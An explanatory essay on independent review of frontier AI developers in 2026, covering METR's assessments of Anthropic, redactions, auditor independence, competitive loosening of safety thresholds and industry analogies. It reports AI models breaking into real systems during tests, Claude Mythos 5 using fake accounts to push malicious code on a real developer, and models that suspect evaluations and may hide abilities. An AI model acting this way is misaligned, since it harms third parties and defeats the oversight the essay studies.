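METR had much more access to Anthropic for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on staffing, AI use and the computing power used in training. METR's list of what else it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of how a future model would perform.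 But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

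According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI in research could help its rivals do the same. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

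METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. One serious gap is the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR found no clear bottleneck, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason for more people to see it.

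The same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compared the company's public claims with its private ones. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level its policy treats as a warning. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

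METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. The public report alone would have given readers little reason to suspect that the company was so close.

| | Test of Mythos 5.1 | Misalignment review | Research speed assessment |
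|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1 September | 20 October | 5 November |
| What METR used | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus 10 business days with the model | Anthropic's internal risk report | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Review and edit | Veto and redact | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Not stated | Nothing | Most of the key evidence |

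The table suggests a trade-off between how much a reviewer sees and how much it can publish. Anthropic could leave the October review untouched because METR had seen only one report. Once METR had seen the company's most valuable secrets, there was much more to remove. But greater access doesn't have to lead to heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it says otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

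### What wider access would add

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the private evidence and publish "reasoned conclusions" based on it. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

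The prospect of an outside review can make a company look harder at its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling material for METR, staff later came across a set of transcripts they had missed and found a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

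Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that access for a few reviewers is enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" a company's safety claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have reviewers investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in the industry could form their own views. Outsiders could also judge the reviewers, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. METR's November assessment, which came a few weeks after she wrote, fell well short of this standard because of the redactions.

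Wider access creates a security risk because every reviewer with sensitive information is another target, and a small non-profit that holds several developers' secrets may be easier to breach than any of those developers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to access public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

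### What AISI and CAISI can test

Governments can pay for larger teams. In 2025 AISI listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of that year it had tested over 30 advanced models, some before release and some after. It examines their abilities in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, how well they work without human help, and whether testers can get round their safeguards. Developers give AISI access voluntarily.

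The American institute that became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That autumn it joined its British counterpart, AISI, in testing OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has had much less money than AISI. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, which would pay for 40 specialists at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, and leave nothing for computers.

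A small team can still find flaws that a developer has missed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the AI could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The work needed people who understood both ordinary software flaws and how models can be tricked, and few people know both fields well.

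Even a well-staffed institute can misjudge a test. In 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did in such tests, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI published a report on the incident and stopped giving models internet access as standard. Reviewers of dangerous models evidently need engineers to contain the models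 as well as scientists to interpret the results.

Non-profits have to raise the money for specialists themselves. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) sought about $15 million in donations for 2026, with roughly $5 million each for measuring capabilities, assessing risk, and testing how well companies monitor their models. The six companies in the Joint Commitment all had to appoint outside auditors by the end of December 2026, so demand for the same specialists was about to rise sharply.

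### Knowledge that only governments have

For some dangers, the people best able to judge a model's answers are legally barred from explaining what is wrong with them. Much of the information needed to design a nuclear weapon is classified, and in the United States that can apply even to information a private researcher works out independently. A company isn't allowed to know all the answers, so it can't write a thorough test of its model's knowledge of nuclear weapons.

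Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists tested Claude models for nuclear risks in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying questions from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's secrecy level allowed Anthropic's staff to use it.

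Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. In August 2025 the company reported that, in a test on a few hundred artificial examples, the classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It did produce some false alarms once it was in use. The arrangement did not require the NNSA to tell Anthropic how to build a weapon, or Anthropic to give the NNSA its users' conversations.

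Independent scientists cannot check a judgement based on classified knowledge. If the NNSA's list left out an important warning sign, probably no one outside the government would find out.

### Models that suspect a test

Every kind of reviewer faces the problem that a model may suspect it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes alignment tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

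A model that considers whether it is being tested might behave just as it would otherwise, but testers then have very few ordinary trials for comparison. At that rate of suspicion, only about 40 of 1,000 trials would show no sign of it. If the model misbehaved in 1% of those and never in the others, there would be a 67% chance that testers saw no misbehaviour. If it never suspected a test and misbehaved in 1% of all trials, 1,000 trials would almost certainly expose it. Even the 40 trials might mislead, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

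When AISI and Anthropic studied the Mythos 5 incident, they found that newer models behaved better in similar situations. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organizations disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models knew they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

Capability thresholds have a related weakness. A model that suspects it is being tested can hide an ability, but it can't fake a working cyberattack that it is unable to carry out. A test can therefore still show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it is much less reliable for showing that a model hasn't, which a developer needs to know before releasing the model under ordinary safeguards. Hidden abilities would also undermine METR's agreement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk, because that agreement depended mainly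 on the models' limited abilities. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

To reduce the risk that a model behaves differently when tested, reviewers can compare test results with records of its real use, look for internal signs that it has detected the test, or examine how the company trained it. All of these methods need information that only the developer has. A reviewer who may only send questions to a finished model for ten days cannot do much of this, so long-term access becomes more valuable as models improve.

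### Who chooses and pays

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Much of the evidence that the two are too close comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

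METR took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access, and a company that disliked a review could invite a different reviewer next time.

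Anthropic sensibly wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But in December 2025 Anthropic announced a business partnership with Accenture, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping customers adopt AI, so a damaging finding about Claude could cost it business. American rules forbid most direct business relationships between a financial auditor and the company it audits.

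The terms of a reviewer's contract can matter as much as money. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing anything. It didn't, but readers of published reviews cannot know whether another developer has blocked a less favorable one. The November terms were better because METR could at least disclose that there were redactions. Even a reviewer with good terms may soften its wording to keep a company's trust, and readers could not detect that from the contract.

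People also move between AI companies and the groups that scrutinise them. Some contributors to the Carnegie study of California's law joined Anthropic, OpenAI and a state agency. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR grew out of a research group set up by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, who later led safety work at the American institute. None of this shows that anyone's judgement was affected, and the Carnegie study disclosed its contributors' moves so readers can judge for themselves. But someone who hopes to work at a company has a reason to go easy on it beforehand, and disclosing the move afterwards can't prevent that.

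### The case for closeness

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that without them, reviewers wouldn't understand the subject. People learn how frontier models work mostly by building them, and only a few companies do that. An institute that refused to hire anyone with ties to a developer would lose many of the people most likely to notice a suspicious benchmark score or a gap in a monitoring system. Companies also share secrets more readily with people they trust.

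METR's record supports this reply. In May 2026, METR published a review which found that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. METR then criticised the company's case on misalignment in October and questioned its public figure for research speed in November. METR also seems to have changed its view, since Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected a substantial speedup.

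The reviews so far give less reassurance about what would happen with a hostile company. After an earlier pilot review, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. Anthropic chose to be reviewed and allowed publication each time, and METR had no power to insist on either. METR's conclusions may also have been more welcome to Anthropic than they appear. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public ten days before the November assessment, and some investors would be pleased to read that its models were improving twice as fast as before. A conflict of interest can lead to exaggerated capabilities as well as hidden risks.

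It seems best to accept that reviewers will know the people they review, and to limit what those people can do to them.

### Safeguards from financial auditing

Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they review, which can compromise their independence. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The United States then tightened its rules with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed how auditors of public companies are chosen, paid and supervised.

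| Rule for auditors of American public companies | Closest equivalent in AI reviews in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The Joint Commitment gives a board committee oversight, but the company hires the auditor |
| The auditor may not own the client's shares or sell it most kinds of consulting | Anthropic has similar criteria of its own |
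| The lead auditor must change after five years | No common rule |
| A firm cannot audit a company whose top finance executives worked on its audit within the past year | No common rule |
| A company that changes its auditor must promptly disclose recent disagreements, and the auditor can respond in public | METR can disclose redactions under some of its agreements |
| A public board inspects audit firms | None, though California will certify reviewers |

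The rule on changing auditors would be among the easiest to copy. A developer could promise to announce when it ends a reviewer's access and to let the reviewer publish its own account. This would make it much harder to dismiss a reviewer quietly, though it would give the reviewer no new power over the company's models. A one-year wait before joining a company one has reviewed would be harder to accept, because people in this field change jobs often. Developers or donors might have to pay reviewers during that year.

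Companies still pay their own auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley, and there is good evidence that this is a problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was often well above. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead had auditors assigned to them at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

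The planned Standards Authority could adopt much of this design by collecting fees from developers, assigning each one an auditor at random, and sending a second team to repeat part of the work. But Gujarat had plenty of auditors and an instrument for measuring smoke. Frontier AI has a few qualified groups, some of which already work for several developers, and each new auditor would need weeks inside a company to learn how it operates. The Authority could introduce the central fund and repeated tests from the start, but random assignment would be a poor idea until more reviewers exist.

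## Whether voluntary thresholds hold under competition

A well-paid and independent auditor can report that a developer has loosened a threshold, but can't remove the developer's reasons for loosening it, many of which come from competition with rivals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

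### Why each company gains by loosening first

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies A and B share a market worth $20 billion a year in profit. Both have promised to hold back dangerous models until their safeguards are ready, which costs each of them $2 billion a year. If one company drops its promise and the other doesn't, the first takes $4 billion of the other's annual profit. But each company that drops its promise also makes a serious accident more likely, which costs A and B an expected $3 billion a year each in lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions.

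| Yearly profit | B keeps the limit | B loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A $8 billion, B $8 billion | A $1 billion, B $11 billion |
| A loosens it | A $11 billion, B $1 billion | A $4 billion, B $4 billion |

Both companies would rather keep the limit together than loosen it together. But each earns $3 billion more by loosening, whatever the other does. If each decides alone, both will loosen, and their profits will be half what they would be if both kept the limit. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else.

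A company would do better to keep the limit if the penalty for loosening it were more than $3 billion, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly affect the choice. The company would also do better to keep the limit if its own expected losses from accidents caused by loosening it were more than $6 billion, instead of $3 billion. Two executives with the same rivals may therefore choose differently because one thinks the technology is more dangerous.

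Companies that expect to compete for years have another reason for restraint. If B would respond to a breach by permanently loosening its own limit, A would gain $3 billion in the first year and lose $4 billion in every later one. If A values future profits as much as current ones, it does better to keep its limit as long as the chance of the competition continuing for another year is always at least 43%. But this deterrent works only if B can tell that A has loosened its limit, which is difficult when thresholds are vague. It also fails if A thinks its next model will automate AI research and put it permanently ahead.

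Competition can also push standards up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices help a company recruit. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the example, a company that gained more than $3 billion a year from attracting better staff would keep the limit without any promise from its rival.

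Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low.

The recruiting argument is most convincing for practices that require little sacrifice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Common limits on the pace of progress would require far more sacrifice, and he thought they required coordination across the industry.

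### Clauses about rivals

Several companies have written into their frameworks that their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The second version of Anthropic's policy had a comparable footnote, which added that if Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would also press the US government to regulate.

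These clauses make some sense for misuse. If anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan a biological attack, filters on a second, equally capable model will stop few attackers. The argument is weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because a rival's unsafe model doesn't reduce the danger from this one.

Under these clauses, once one company loosens its safeguards, a second may cite the first to justify loosening its own, and a third may cite both, even though each has followed its own framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively.

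Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Time magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Making delay depend on being ahead is sensible, because the leader has the most room to wait. But in a close race every developer can honestly believe that someone else is ahead, in which case the condition would not require any of them to delay.

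### Weak texts and broken promises

A company's safety commitments can fail because it promises very little or because it promises a lot and doesn't follow through. Two studies from 2025 examined these failures separately.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the written promises in twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

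They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80% and 20% while another scored 30% and 70%. Each would average 50%, but a company that copied the better practice on both would score 75%. The ceiling for the real frameworks was 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
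|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Every promise counted in the ceiling already appears in some competitor's framework, which makes it harder for a company to argue that competition rules such promises out. The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that has never stated this can loosen its limit without outsiders noticing.

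The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which came from earlier work led by one of the study's co-authors. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also relied on published commitments, which staff may not follow, so a company could ignore its document and still keep its score of 34%.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses a rubric to score sixteen companies on public evidence that they kept the eight commitments of 2023. Fifteen of the companies had signed by September 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

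A company that scored zero may still have kept its word by guarding its weights well without publishing anything about it, so the study measures disclosure as much as conduct. But competitors have to rely on the same public evidence. If one company cannot tell whether another protects its weights, it has less reason to keep paying to protect its own.

The White House had also changed the scope of the promises between the two rounds of signing. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, which excluded a model that merely matched the leaders. For the second group, they covered models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, so they could also apply to companies behind the frontier.

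Neither study tested whether competition caused the failures. The scores varied widely among companies in the same industry, which suggests that managers have more freedom than the payoff table implies. Following one policy through its revisions is a more useful way to see how competition affects a threshold.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's first policy lasted 13 months. Version 3.0 lasted 37 days, and by July 2026 the company had reached version 3.4. Some revisions, such as the rewritten biological threshold, made the text more precise, while others reduced what the company had to do. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, since insiders are very hard to stop, but Anthropic made it just eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3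 protections.

OpenAI had made a comparable cut a month earlier, when it removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

The largest change was version 3.0. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy replaced this pledge with more flexible responses. It also dropped cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as an ability to investigate and test for but had not tied to fixed safeguards. That promise was fairly weak, but within about two months of dropping it, Anthropic had a model that could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network.

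Anthropic said it revised the policy partly because of what it had learned from using it. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped, and a single developer might be unable to build the strongest protections, which are meant to stop hostile states from stealing a model. Anthropic also feared that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest safeguards would determine how fast the technology advanced. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

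These reasons apply to the whole policy, though the first is less convincing for cyberattacks, which testers can simulate in full, than for biology.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes within Anthropic, thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a question of trust, because the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic had always had competitors, so people who joined or supported the company because of that commitment could reasonably have expected it to apply when rivals were close. A limit that a company can drop because of pressure from rivals gives little protection against that pressure.

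The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was less critical. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It welcomes the regular risk reports the new policy requires, but notes that they still rely mostly on what Anthropic chooses to report. It also warns that other developers may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

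The risk reports have already been useful, since METR found weaknesses in them that outsiders could not otherwise have discussed. Anthropic replaced its promise to stop with a promise to explain, and it has mostly given real explanations. Whether the change was good depends on what the company does when it reaches a threshold, a decision it had to make in November.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

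Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company reported its progress toward that threshold in investor documents. In its filing of 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that such a delay in noticing had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions and reports finding no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

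Anthropic relied partly on a forecast, as its policy allows. Zinner gives a good reason for allowing forecasts: by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already over. A forecast can give earlier warning but is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expects progress to be.

Anthropic could have made the announcement earlier. METR had suggested that the July models might have crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned against that view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. With so much room for interpretation, a company under competitive pressure could have waited months longer without clearly breaking its own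 rule.

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company instead plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats from people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment, and it wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

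Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as showing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. He noted that its business plan relied on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on model capabilities to work on safety. Anthropic held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

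Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and he attributed the delay to a higher standard rather than to any incident. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore accepted a competitive disadvantage, although its policy would have allowed it to start on time.

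### What the delay achieved

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. The median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because staff can still run smaller experiments and improve their methods during the delay, and the next training run benefits from what they learned.

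The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

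*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates aren't independent, because both use the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

If engineers spend the six weeks making the weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. Outsiders won't be able to judge whether it is safer until Anthropic or its evaluators report what changed.

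The delay doesn't seem to have upset investors. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the essay appeared. One morning's trading proves little, but it fits Amodei's view that the market sometimes rewards caution. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails, though a company gives up much less by calling for a rule that would bind everyone than by delaying its own model.

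### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work at least twice in 2026. On 18 August, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, when the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

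The second pause led to lasting changes. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI stopped training to fix the leak, which a company that had decided to race at any cost would not have done.

But an 11-day pause is much easier to accept than a limit with no end date, and no competitor was likely to build a decisive lead in that time. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful. It had just caused the industry's most notorious accident, and California's attorney general was investigating. In the payoff table's terms, its expected loss from another accident had risen sharply. The September pause followed a visible failure of containment, so it shows that a company will stop to repair something that has gone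 wrong. It gives less reason to think that a company will stop because a test score has passed a threshold in its framework while everything still appears to work.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. In 1988 its trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety principles that every member had to adopt.

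In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect on pollution. They used the emissions that about 3,600 American factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type. This let them compare members of the association with nonmembers.

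Members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more to begin with, so the programme may have improved their reputations without much improving their conduct. Membership required companies to adopt the codes, but the association had expelled nobody for failing to follow them and did not require outside inspections. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) later found that members' toxic air pollution was about 16% higher than that of comparable plants outside the programme.

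The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. The difference makes economic sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on the neighbours. The accident study also covered a later period, so tougher enforcement may explain part of the difference.

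This gives some hope for AI, since developers also want to avoid accidents. But an attack that a criminal carries out with a model's help is more like pollution, because most of its victims have nothing to do with the developer.

### The nuclear operators' institute

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December to inspect the industry's plants. Every company that operated a commercial reactor joined. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' fear that another accident at any plant could close all of them.

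INPO inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include engineers from other utilities, who know the work and can take good ideas back to their own plants. The institute grades each plant and tells the chief executive the result. It also discussed the grades at a private yearly meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the others whose businesses that plant endangered. A poor grade could raise a plant's insurance costs.

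Safety improved a great deal. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, but fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can tell how much, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no comparison group, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its own rules in the same period.

The case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that INPO's private pressure needed backing from a public agency, the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC found operators asleep on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the plant's owner, whose top executives soon left. But INPO and the NRC both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten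 almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

### What made the outcomes differ

| | Responsible Care in its first decade | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Not required | Every plant, about every two years | Six companies have agreed to appoint auditors |
| Consequences of poor results | None in practice | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance costs | None fixed in advance |
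| Competition for customers | Strong | Weak | Very strong |
| Who suffers from one member's failure | Mostly neighbours, sometimes the whole industry's reputation | Potentially every operator | Mostly outsiders, sometimes other developers |
| Regulator who can shut a member down | For breaches of separate environmental laws | NRC | The European Commission, but no American agency with a clear legal power |

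Neither industry published its members' results, so openness doesn't explain why the nuclear programme did better. Inspections and penalties are a more likely explanation. The NRC supported INPO much as the SEC supports FINRA.

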